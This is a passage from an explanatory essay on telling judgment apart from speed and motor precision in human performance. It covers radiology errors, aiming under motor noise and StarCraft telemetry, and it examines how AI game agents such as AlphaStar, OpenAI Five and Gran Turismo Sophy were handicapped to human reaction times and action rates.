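The method can also show why one group is slower than another. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2022) tested 54 people aged 21 to 80 in *Age-related increases in reaction time result from slower preparation, not delayed initiation*. On average, participants started moving after 290 milliseconds but needed only 195 to prepare. Older participants were slower because they took longer to prepare. The wait of about 90 milliseconds between being ready and starting to move didn't grow with age.

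Preparation in these experiments includes both seeing the target and planning the reach, and choosing where to go is trivial once the target is visible. The results are therefore better evidence about perceptual-motor speed than about judgment. Players in a real game may also keep deciding after they start to move.

### Sorting missed lesions by where radiologists looked

Measurements in milliseconds are of little help with a radiologist who studies a chest X-ray for half a minute. But researchers can track the radiologist's eyes and sort the mistakes by how far each one got. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody did this in 1978 with lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer. They divided the nodules that radiologists missed into three groups:

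- *Search errors*, about 30% of the misses: the radiologist never looked at the nodule.
- *Recognition errors*, about 25%: the radiologist's eyes landed on it, but too briefly to recognize it.
- *Decision errors*, about 45%: the radiologist looked at it for long enough to recognize it but didn't report it.

Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) found similar proportions in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?* They tracked the eye movements of 17 radiologists looking for masses in breast X-rays, and counted a miss as a decision error if the radiologist had looked at the mass for more than half a second. Of the misses, 25% were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 50% were decision errors.

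The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary. A radiologist can stare at a spot for a second without seeing anything odd, and can notice a lesion slightly to one side of where they are looking. Wolfe and colleagues showed that the proportion in each group depends on how close the eyes must come to a mass before it counts as looked at.

Even so, the classification matters when someone claims that a program reads X-rays better than people. If a program found 100 nodules that radiologists had missed, and the 1978 proportions held, the radiologists would never have looked at about 30 of them. The program might have found those by examining the whole image. To compare judgment alone, an evaluator could mark the same suspicious spots, some of them harmless, for the radiologists and the program, and ask both which are nodules.

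## Where judgment depends on movement skill

Marked spots on an X-ray make a fair test of judgment because a radiologist can finish deciding before doing anything by hand. But in much skilled action, people start moving before they have finished choosing, and the best choice depends on how well they can carry out each option. If deciding and moving aren't separate stages, an evaluator can't simply subtract the effect of one from a score.

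### Decisions that continue during a movement

In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009), three people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They answered by moving a handle to a target 20 centimetres away on that side, and the dots vanished as soon as they began to move. Most reaches went straight to a target, but some headed for one and then curved across to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, so all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

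The participants saw nothing new once they were moving, so any change of mind had to come from dots they had already seen. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the participants' non-decision time at 300 to 400 milliseconds. Random fluctuations in the dots during the last few hundred milliseconds before movement had little effect on the first choice. When participants changed their minds, however, these late fluctuations tended to favour the second choice, because they had arrived too late for the first decision but in time to revise it.

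People were therefore still deciding after they began to move. Recording only the first direction of each reach would underestimate their judgment, and pairing the final answer with the reaction time would make them look faster and more accurate than they were at any single moment.

Whether people change their minds also depends on the movement itself. Two of the participants did so less often when told to respond more slowly, and some movements, such as a jump of the eyes, end too quickly for anyone to redirect them. People also change their minds less when the targets are further apart, according to *Embodied decisions as active inference*. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) mechanically disturbed people's arms during a reach and found that they were more likely to switch targets if the hand was moving slowly and was already near the other target. Late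 evidence is probably not the only cause of these changes. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that most changes followed unusually slow first responses, which suggests a different mechanism.

Even the effort of answering can affect a choice. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) had ten people judge whether similar dots were moving left or right, and answer by moving the hand on that side. The researchers gradually increased the resistance on the left handle to 1.8 times that on the right, slowly enough that most participants didn't notice. People became less willing to answer "left". They now needed about 4% more of the dots to be moving left before they were equally likely to give either answer.

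In a later experiment with 14 people, the bias carried over to spoken answers, although speaking was no harder than before. It was a little under half as large as in the hand movements. When Hagura and colleagues asked another group to detect motion in a particular direction, people needed more evidence before reporting motion towards the stiffer handle, but they were no worse at telling real motion from random dots.

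A stiff or awkward control can therefore bias people's answers as well as delay them, and subtracting the movement time won't remove the bias. This bias matters mainly when the choice is close, because a shift of a few per cent won't change the answer for a cloud that is obviously drifting left.

A theory that Paul Cisek proposed in 2007 would explain such results. Cisek suggested that the brain prepares several possible movements at once, and that these compete as incoming information favours one or another, until one wins. In the traditional account, the brain decides what to do and then plans the movement. If Cisek is right, there is no clear point where deciding ends and execution begins, and anything that makes a movement easier could help it win.

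*Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* describes recordings from monkeys in which activity in a movement-planning area of the brain reflected both of two possible targets. Once a cue showed which target was correct, the signal for that target grew and the other faded. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people choosing between two targets start more slowly than people with one target, but find it easier to stop. This is what one would expect if two half-prepared movements were inhibiting each other.

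Other findings are harder to interpret. When people must start moving before they know which of two targets is correct, they at first aim between them, which could mean they are averaging two competing plans. But they do this less when the targets are far apart or when a barrier makes the middle route harder to take, so they may be deliberately keeping both options open. Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* calls Cisek's hypothesis influential but largely untested. The changes of mind and the effect of effort are problems for an evaluator even if the hypothesis is wrong.

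### Aiming with an unsteady hand

Someone who throws ten darts at one point will hit ten different points. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning* attributes this scatter to motor noise, random variation in the signals that control the muscles. The noise grows with the size of the signal. Part of the scatter may arise earlier, during planning. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* argues from recordings of monkeys that the brain doesn't plan the same movement identically each time. A person can therefore choose where to aim but not exactly where the dart lands.

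Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested in 2003 whether people allow for the scatter in their own movements. Participants had to touch a screen quickly, with a reward for touching inside a green circle and a penalty for touching inside a red circle that partly overlapped it. Someone with a perfectly steady hand could aim at any part of the green circle outside the red one, but someone less steady should aim further from the red circle, and further still if the penalty rises. The participants did shift their aim this way, and they won close to the most that anyone with their scatter could expect.

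A simplified version with invented payoffs shows how the best decision depends on the hand. Suppose a person touches a line on a screen. Landing between 0 and 20 millimetres earns 1 point, landing below 0 costs 5, and landing beyond 20 earns nothing. The person's touches follow a bell curve around the point they aim at, with a standard deviation of s millimetres. Their average score is

average score = P(between 0 and 20) − 5 × P(below 0).

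If the person aims slightly further from 0, a few touches that would have landed just below 0 now land just above it, and each gains 6 points (from −5 to 1). A few others now land just beyond 20, and each loses 1 point. The two effects balance when the bell curve is six times as high at 20 as it is at 0. Solving for that point gives

best aim = 10 + (ln 6 / 20) × s² ≈ 10 + 0.0896 × s² millimetres.

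The best aim is therefore 10.4 millimetres for someone with a standard deviation of 2, and 13.2 for someone with a standard deviation of 6.

| Aim | Average score, s = 2 mm | Average score, s = 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm (the middle) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10.4 mm | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 13.2 mm | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Suppose a machine has the steady hand and a person the unsteady one. If the person copied the machine's aim, they would score 0.69 instead of 0.79. An evaluator who treated the machine's aim as correct would mark the person down for aiming 2.8 millimetres too far to the right, even though that was the person's best choice. The evaluator should instead compare the person's score with the best possible score for someone with the same scatter.

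People also seem to choose sensibly between speed and precision. In an experiment reported in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007), a target steadily lost value, so moving faster earned more per hit but made a miss more likely. The results of 13 of the 16 participants were indistinguishable from the best possible, given how quickly each person's accuracy fell as they sped up.

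But good results don't prove that people know their own scatter. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* points out that experiments like the one with the circles aren't very sensitive to whether they do. In the example above, someone with a standard deviation of 6 who believed it was 4.7 would aim at 12 millimetres and still earn 98% of the best possible average. People aren't always close to the best, either. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports poorer choices about when to move if an error in one direction is penalized more than an error in the other.

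An evaluator using this method has to measure scatter in the task itself. In *Effect of juggling expertise on pointing performance in peripheral vision*, expert jugglers were steadier than beginners at juggling but no steadier at pointing to targets at the edge of their vision, a task they hadn't practised.

### How experts gain time

A fast bowler's delivery in cricket reaches the batter in about half a second. Good batters seem to have all the time they need, even though their reactions appear to be no faster than other people's. In 1987, the psychologist Peter McLeod tested the reactions of international players by filming them on a pitch prepared to make the ball bounce unpredictably. They took about 200 milliseconds to adjust to the bounce, which is similar to ordinary reaction times in a laboratory.

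Part of skilled cricket batters' advantage comes from starting earlier. In a temporal-occlusion experiment, researchers cut off a film of an opponent's action at a chosen moment and ask the viewer what will happen next. In 2006, Sean Müller, Bruce Abernethy and Damian Farrow showed batters films of bowlers cut off this way and asked them to predict the type of delivery and where the ball would bounce. Highly skilled players could use some early cues, especially from the bowling hand and arm, that weaker players couldn't.

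Experts also look in more useful places. In 2000 Michael Land and McLeod tracked the eyes of three batters of different skill levels as they faced a bowling machine. The batters watched the ball leave the machine, then looked ahead to where they expected it to bounce and waited for it there. The better batters looked ahead sooner.

Anticipation can easily look like a fast reaction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batter begins a shot 100 milliseconds after the ball leaves the bowler's hand, too soon to be a reaction to the release. If the batter was responding to the angle of the bowler's wrist 120 milliseconds before the release, the reaction took an ordinary 220 milliseconds. The batter gained those 120 milliseconds by knowing what the wrist angle meant. This is judgment, because it involves working out what to do from the information available. An evaluator who removed it as "speed"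 would remove part of what makes the batter good.

The evaluator can hide the early cue or make it misleading. If the batter's advantage then disappears, it came from anticipation, but if it remains, the batter may see or move faster. The same test would work for a Melee player who seems to block an attack before it begins.

Anticipation is still related to movement skill. In a 2008 study, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues showed people films of basketball free throws, stopping the films at various points. Elite players predicted earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists whether the ball would go in. The coaches and journalists had also watched many shots, so practicing a movement may help people judge it in others, although the elite players could have differed from them in other ways.

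### What distinguishes good StarCraft players

Judgment and speed can be hard to tell apart in records of real games. *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (Thompson, Blair and colleagues, 2013) analysed one StarCraft II game from each of 3,360 players in seven skill groups, from the Bronze league up to professionals. Players can see only part of the map in detail, so they have to move the view around, and a recording shows when they moved it and what they did there. The researchers measured 15 features of play, including action latency, the delay between moving the view and acting. They then trained classifiers to distinguish players from different groups, usually two levels apart, and ranked the features by how much they helped.

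Action latency was clearly the best measure for telling Gold players from Diamond players, and Platinum from Masters. It averaged about 720 milliseconds, roughly three times as long as a simple reaction, so players were probably spending much of that time understanding the scene and choosing what to do. Thompson and colleagues also think it reflects both perception and decision-making. The measure that best tracks skill in the middle leagues therefore mixes speed with judgment, which an evaluator wants to separate. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* reports that action latency also varies with a player's race, or faction, in the game.

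Between Diamond players and professionals, the order was different. Actions per minute came first, followed by two measures of how players used hotkeys, which select a whole group of units at once. Action latency was fourth. This ranking is less certain than the others because the comparison included only 55 professionals. The classifier was right 97% of the time, but always guessing "Diamond" would have been right 94% of the time.

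When Bronze players were compared with professionals, selecting units by hotkey looked more important than action latency, but the reverse was true in all four comparisons that didn't include professionals. An evaluator therefore can't assume that whatever separates beginners from professionals also explains the gap between a machine and the particular people in the baseline.

Response delay also changes with age. In *Over the Hill at 24*, Thompson, Blair and Henrey (2014) studied 3,305 of the same players, aged 16 to 44, and estimated that action latency starts to rise at 24, with a plausible range of 20 to 29. They found no sign that skill protects players from this slowing. A 39-year-old in the Bronze league would typically take about 150 milliseconds longer to act than an otherwise equal 24-year-old. With 200 such delays in a 15-minute game, that adds up to 30 seconds.

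Older players still competed successfully with younger ones in the same league. They used fewer units and abilities that need precise targeting, and they gave more attack orders through the small overview map, which avoids having to move the view. Thompson and colleagues suggest that these players may have been compensating for slower responses. Older expert typists similarly maintain their speed by reading further ahead in the text.

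The explanation is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. If it is right, choosing a simpler army is good judgment for a slower player, much as aiming at 13.2 millimetres is for someone with an unsteady hand. Someone who saw only the choice of army might wrongly conclude that the older player understood the game less well.

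Laboratory tests of elite players give a cleaner measure of speed, but they reveal little about judgment. Phillips and Green (2024), in *Associations Between Cognitive Performance and Extreme Expertise in Different Competitive eSports*, tested 34 top players of fighting games, 17 top players of rhythm games (in which people press keys in time with music) and 28 people with little or no gaming experience. The fighting-game experts took 238 milliseconds on average to press a key after seeing a circle or hearing a beep, the rhythm-game experts took 237 and the inexperienced group took 298. The groups didn't differ significantly in abstract reasoning or in memory for positions.

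The experts' 60-millisecond lead is useful in a fast game, but much of it may not come from expertise. Novice and intermediate fighting-game players took 259 and 257 milliseconds, so the experts were only about 20 milliseconds faster than people they would probably beat easily. Participants also used their own computers, and keen players may own more responsive screens and keyboards. The reasoning test was eight abstract puzzles, so equal scores don't show that experts and non-players would judge equally well in a fighting game.

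### Knowledge within motor skill

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer suggest dividing physical skill into knowledge of what to do and when to do it, and motor acuity, which is the precision with which someone carries out the chosen action. They argue that skill requires both, contrary to a long tradition that treats physical skill as independent of factual knowledge.

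Supporters of that tradition often cite the patient H.M., who could no longer form new conscious memories. Over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practicing. Stanley and Krakauer reply that he still needed someone to tell him what to do each time. In their view, his acuity improved without conscious memory, but acuity alone would not have let him do the task.

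Their distinction supports counting the batter's reading of the wrist as judgment and a steadier hand as execution. It is harder to apply to what people know about their own movements. Someone who knows that their touches scatter by 6 millimetres can use that knowledge to choose where to aim, but the choice is right only for a person whose touches scatter that much. People may also be unable to put such knowledge into words, just as the surgeons left out many of their decisions while teaching, so an evaluator may have to infer it from their actions.

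### Which tasks allow a clean separation

An evaluator can cleanly separate judgment from movement skill if people can finish choosing before they move and the value of each option doesn't depend on who carries it out. Forecasting meets both conditions, as does chess with ample time. Some parts of physical tasks do too, such as choosing a wire loop to remove a polyp shown in photographs, provided that all the doctors are equally skilled with any given loop. In these cases, an evaluator can reasonably report one figure for decision quality.

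Aiming at a target fails the second condition, but the evaluator can still measure judgment if the payoffs are known and the person's scatter is stable. The result shows how well the person decides where to aim given that scatter, but not how well they would decide with less scatter, since they might not adjust their aim.

A Melee match, a table tennis rally and deciding how hard to push during a colonoscopy fail both conditions. People keep deciding as they move, and nobody knows exactly what each option was worth to that person at that moment. Pausing a replay and asking the player for the best move helps, but the answer depends on whether the player assumes their own movement skill or perfect execution. The evaluator can ask for both answers and report a range.

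The aiming example shows why a single figure for the effect of poor judgment would be arbitrary. A person with a standard deviation of 6 who aims at the middle of the target scores 0.67, which is 0.12 less than they could score by aiming at 13.2 millimetres. If they moved as precisely as the machine, the same aim would barely lower their score. Their poor decision therefore accounts for between 0 and 0.12 of the machine's 0.33-point lead, depending on whose precision the evaluator assumes.

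## Limiting a machine to human speed and precision

An evaluator who can't separate judgment from movement skill in a person's score can try handicapping the machine instead. A *handicap* adds delay to a machine's responses, or limits its action rate or precision, to bring it near human levels. If the machine still wins, speed and precision probably don't explain its lead. This inference holds only if the handicap is realistic. In several well-known contests with professional players, the builders matched some human limits but not others.

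### Three kinds of handicap

A *reaction delay* makes a machine act on old information. Software holds back what the machine observes so that it responds to an attack, say, 250 milliseconds after the attack begins. The machine's own processing time counts towards this total, so if it already needs 50 milliseconds to compute and send a command, the evaluator adds only 200.

To test who decides better in the same time, the machine's delay should match people's non-decision time instead of their whole response time. In an invented example, players take 450 milliseconds to pick the right block, including 280 to see the attack and press the button. A machine with a 280-millisecond delay has the same 170 milliseconds left to choose, but with a 450-millisecond delay it would have to choose instantly to keep up. Fitted non-decision times are unreliable for individuals, so a group average is a safer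 target. The evaluator can also vary the machine's delay from one response to the next as much as people's delays vary, which prevents the machine from learning to time its moves around a constant delay.

An *action-rate limit* caps how many commands a machine may issue in a given period. Video game players usually measure this rate in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command, or effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out repeated and empty ones. The evaluator should measure the human rate during the most important moments, such as fights, and apply the limit over short periods. A limit of 300 actions counted over a whole minute would let a machine do nothing for 50 seconds and then issue 30 commands a second for ten seconds.

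*Added error* shifts each click or shot a random distance from the point the machine chose. People miss by more when they hurry, so a fixed amount of error isn't realistic. If a player's clicks have a standard deviation of 6 pixels in each direction, 96% of them land on a round target with a radius of 15 pixels. If hurrying doubles the standard deviation to 12 pixels, only 54% do. The evaluator can time people as they click on targets like those in the game, then give the machine more error when it moves faster.

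Imposing one human limit on a machine doesn't impose the others. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) lists reaction time, perception, memory and attention to several things at once as separate constraints, along with operating errors and tiredness.

### Whether the machine retrains

A machine that learned to play with instant reactions may depend on them. If an evaluator adds a delay afterwards, the machine will keep trying moves that now come too late. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that bots often become too weak to seem competent when developers remove their perfect precision. Some of this weakness may come from tactics that no longer suit the bot, which training under the new limit could correct. People have had years to adapt to their own reaction times, so a machine that has trained under the limit is a fairer opponent.

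A test without retraining can still be informative if the machine wins, because it has won under limits it wasn't trained for and retraining would probably make it stronger. If it loses, the evaluator can't tell whether it makes bad decisions or learned decisions that suit acting faster than the limits allow.

Retraining also has a drawback, because it produces a different player. The new version may use different tactics, and its training may have gone better or worse for unrelated reasons. The difference between the two versions' scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of speed alone.

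### AlphaStar's first matches

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa), by five games to none each. DeepMind had limited its action rate over four periods, using values from human statistics:

| Period | Limit | Most actions in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
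| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

These limits left a lot of room for bursts. An agent could alternate five seconds at 600 APM with five seconds of rest for a whole game without breaking any limit, because it would issue at most 100 commands in any 15 seconds, 150 in any 30 and 300 in any minute. If it timed the bursts to match fights, it could fight at 600 APM and average only 300.

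DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave the agent's average rate as 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. The agent's average delay between observing and acting was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire hotkeys had raised TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

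*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) used the replays to show that average actions per minute (APM) were misleading. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615. Both figures were lower for AlphaStar, but MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between two groups without giving either an order, perhaps to warm up. AlphaStar's peak came in the fight that probably decided the game, when most of its commands moved units, chose targets or used special abilities.

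Extra clicks like MaNa's can raise a player's rate without improving their play. Korzekwa added such clicks in a game against the built-in opponent and averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in an ordinary game that went about as well.

Korzekwa examined 15 more replays of professional matches to find out how fast people act in combat. Players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but in combat they mostly peaked at 200 to 350. One professional won a match with a combat peak of only 215. Peaks above 350 tended to mix combat commands with orders for new units, which a player can repeat by holding down a key. Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM with combat commands alone.

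In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had a burst of nearly 500 actions per minute. On 14 occasions, it averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat. It also sent its commands directly to the game, so it never missed a click.

Korzekwa, who isn't an expert player, judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and the software sometimes misplaced commands by a few seconds. But errors from these sources would have to be large to close the gap between 350 and 500 actions per minute. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, while warning that the question was harder to settle than many critics thought. The replays show that AlphaStar's lower average click rate was no evidence that it made better decisions, though they don't show that its decisions were poor.

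DeepMind also pointed to a version that had to move a camera around the map and came close to the original in internal ratings. This result concerns what the agent could see, not how fast it could act, and the ratings came from games against other agents. A camera version lost to MaNa, but Korzekwa notes that it had trained for only half as long as the agents that had won, which may partly explain the loss.

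### AlphaStar under a stricter limit

DeepMind tightened the limits later in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that could issue at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, down from 50. This version also had to use a camera view, and professional players helped choose the conditions.

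This version needed about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also decided in advance how long to wait before looking again, on average 370 milliseconds. If every wait had been that long, a surprise would on average have come halfway through one, and the agent would have reacted after about 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds, which is close to a human reaction time. But only the 110 milliseconds was a fixed limit, because the agent chose its own waits and could have reacted faster in a fight by choosing shorter ones.

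AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had opted in to the experiment. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players with each. Its Protoss version won 25 of its last 30 games, and its Terran and Zerg versions each won 18 of 30.

Those ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. Vinyals and colleagues used the same method to rate TLO at 6,334, higher than all three, although the 2018 version had beaten TLO 5–0. This is consistent with the earlier bursts having helped, but it isn't strong evidence, because in the 2018 games TLO didn't play the race TLO uses professionally. The later version also had to handle the camera, three races and four maps, while the earlier one had played only one race on one map.

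Vinyals and colleagues also compared AlphaStar's EPM with that of human players:

| Race | Average, AlphaStar / people | 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar / people | Maximum, AlphaStar / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

AlphaStar now had slightly higher averages than people and much lower peaks. But the human peaks are a poor guide to fighting speed. The peak of 4,166 actions a minute is 69 a second, more than anyone can choose and carry out one by one. It probably comes from a held-down key, since Korzekwa notes that a computer can register more than 100 repeats a second. The table also doesn't separate fights from the rest of the game.

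Replays give better evidence that the new limit was realistic. Korzekwa looked briefly at online games in which people believed they had played AlphaStar, and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, all outside combat. TLO, who helped design the limits and co-wrote the paper, called AlphaStar's control excellent but wrote that it "doesn't feel superhuman". AlphaStar still had some advantages, such as selecting any set of units without a mouse, although Vinyals and colleagues saw little sign that it exploited them.

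### Changing the action limit

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the limit mattered by training Protoss agents under seven different limits. They then rated each agent in 11,000 games against a fixed set of other agents, using the Elo system with zero as the rating of a program that never acts.

| Action limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
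| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the allowed rate lowered the agent's rating by only 4 points, which would barely change its chance of winning a game. Even at a tenth of the rate (about 26 actions a minute), the agent rated 1,145, far above the 603 of the game's built-in "elite" opponent. These agents could evidently play reasonably well without clicking quickly. But the drop to 1,145 shows that speed still mattered below a certain point, since an agent with so few actions can't direct every unit that needs an order.

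The drop of 148 points at the top of the range must come from what the agents learned. An agent without a limit could always choose to act as slowly as one with a limit, so extra speed can't make the best possible play worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent more of their training refining unit control and less learning varied strategies. If so, the limit improved the agent's judgment as well as restricting its speed.

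For the same reason, the difference between the limited and unlimited agents doesn't measure how much speed helps. With longer training, the unlimited agent might have learned the missing strategies and overtaken the others. The test used one map, one race and much less training than the full system had. It also used only machine opponents, so the results can't show how much a burst of 500 APM would help against a person who can't match it.

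Vinyals and colleagues separately tested an agent that had learned only by imitating human games, and found that AlphaStar's limit made no difference to how well the agent played. That is unsurprising, because an agent that copies people would rarely need to act faster than they do. The result is weak evidence of how the limit would affect an agent that has learned by itself to rely on speed.

### Reaction time and aim in Quake III

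DeepMind's agents for *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter, show the effects of a handicap both with and without retraining. The agents played Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flag and can send opponents back to their starting point by "tagging" them. The agents saw the game as pixels and acted through a simulated controller.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that its agents were faster and more accurate than the 40 people who played with and against them. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48% for people. The 559 milliseconds includes deciding to shoot and taking aim, so it isn't a pure reaction time. Strong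 human players weren't significantly quicker on this measure than average ones, which suggests that something else made them better.

People had advantages too. They saw a sharper picture and had finer control, which may be why 17% of their tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents'. Limiting only the agents' reactions and aim would not remove these advantages.

Jaderberg and colleagues first reduced the agents' accuracy without retraining them, and measured how often they beat a team of the game's scripted bots. The agents won less often as their accuracy fell, but even at human accuracy they won more often than people did. But their average lead in flags was no larger than people's, so the remaining advantage was modest.

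Slowing the agents' tags had less effect. Their win rate didn't change until their average response time passed 375 milliseconds, and it fell to 85% at 448. The test stopped well short of the human average of 559. It also interfered only with shooting, so the agents could still steer and dodge using fresh information.

A later experiment, reported in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), dealt with this problem by delaying everything the agents saw by 267 milliseconds and training them with the delay. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. Their lead therefore probably came mostly from where they went and when, which is much closer to judgment than shooting is.

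An agent whose judgment is good on average can still have large weaknesses. Two professional games testers played against a pair of the original, undelayed agents on a single complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had learned to avoid the routes the agents usually took. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. Against the delayed agents, testers looking for weaknesses won 30%. The similar figures suggest that the delay didn't weaken the agents much, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

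### What a matched delay leaves unequal

OpenAI Five, the system of agents that played Dota 2, had a reaction time close to a person's partly by accident. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the agents processed only every fourth frame to save computing power. The game also kept running while they computed each action. As a result, they responded to a new event after five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). People usually take 250 milliseconds to react, and probably need longer during a game.

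Even with the delay, the agents still had their other advantage of receiving all the available information at once, without clicking for it. Five copies of one network controlled the five characters, and each copy received almost the same information, whereas human teammates have to tell each other what they see. Berner and colleagues don't believe that these differences in information introduced a significant bias, but they didn't test this. The question matters for a claim about judgment because the agents' well-timed group attacks could have come from better tactics or simply from all seeing nearly the same information at once.

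OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but excluding those it still won 99%. These results are strong evidence that it could beat human teams at this version of the game, which allowed only 17 of the 117 characters, but they don't show how much its decisions contributed. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch that beat the original in more than 98% of games. That comparison is better evidence about decisions, since both sides were machines with similar speed and information.

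Human and machine endurance can also remain unequal after the machine's reactions are delayed. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes three agents built for duels in the game *Blade & Soul*. Each agent had an average delay of 230 milliseconds, which matched the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides also had the same type of character and the same skills.

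The agents differed mainly in how aggressively they had learned to fight. Against five professionals, the aggressive agent won 11 games and lost 1, the balanced agent won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive agent won 5 and lost 5. Two of the professionals, who had tested the agents before the public matches, said in an interview that people often need short breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never gave them.

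The agents' results against another machine support this explanation. Each played 1,000 games against the same baseline agent, and the aggressive agent won 59.5%, slightly less than the other two (63.8% and 63.2%). It seems to have been no better at the game overall, but much better at beating people. Each agent played only 10 or 12 games against people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, an evaluator who knew only that the delay was matched might have taken the 11–1 score as evidence of superior judgment. Attacking without pause is good judgment for a machine that doesn't tire, but a person who tried it might soon be exhausted.

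### Racing cars and table tennis

It is easy to confuse how often a machine acts with how quickly it reacts. Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that plays the racing game *Gran Turismo*, adjusted its steering and speed ten times a second. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that this rate gave it no particular advantage over professional players. But a referee pointed out in Nature's *Peer Review File* that decision frequency isn't the same as delay, and asked how the agent would perform with a 250-millisecond delay.

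Without an added delay, the agent could respond in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while professional athletes need at least 200 to 250. Its builders therefore trained versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three still lapped faster than any human driver, so fast reactions were evidently not necessary for a record lap.

A delay is a mild handicap in a time trial, however, because hardly anything unexpected happens. At 300 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 250 milliseconds, but a driver who knows the track and remembers the last few commands can predict where it will be. The agent had exact figures for the car's position and velocity, and a map of roughly the next six seconds of track. The delay tests also left in place two differences that another referee noted in Nature's *Peer Review File*: human drivers have to estimate the car's state from what they see, hear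 and feel, and their hands and feet don't carry out every command exactly.

In time trials on three tracks, the agent beat a top driver on all three by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. On the closest track, the gap was about 0.2% of the lap time, so small errors could matter a great deal. To compare the agent's and the driver's choices of racing line and braking points, an evaluator could add human-sized errors to the agent's controls and to its estimate of the car's position, then retrain it.

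Racing against opponents requires other kinds of judgment, but a faster car can hide mistakes in that judgment. In Wurman and colleagues' published race results, four copies of the agent beat four of the world's best drivers by 104 points to 52, yet Wurman and colleagues wrote that the agent lacked strategic savvy. A referee who studied an earlier set of races observed that a car that fast on its own needs little skill at overtaking, because it stays in front once it gets there. In one race, three copies of the agent ended up close together and fell behind the other cars. The referee suspected that they had tried to pass at bad times, when an experienced driver would have followed and waited.

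The agent has since become a permanent feature of the game, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). The company's newer work includes the table tennis robot Ace.

Reaction time probably matters more in table tennis than on an empty track, because each shot brings new information. A ball travelling at 15 metres a second covers the length of the table in about 180 milliseconds. A person who waited for the ball to leave the opponent's bat would often respond too late, and so has to read the opponent's swing. Ace detects the ball after about 8.5 milliseconds, although its total delay is longer because it also has to plan a stroke and move its arm. It can watch the ball for most of its flight, so it may return shots that a person could reach only by anticipating them.

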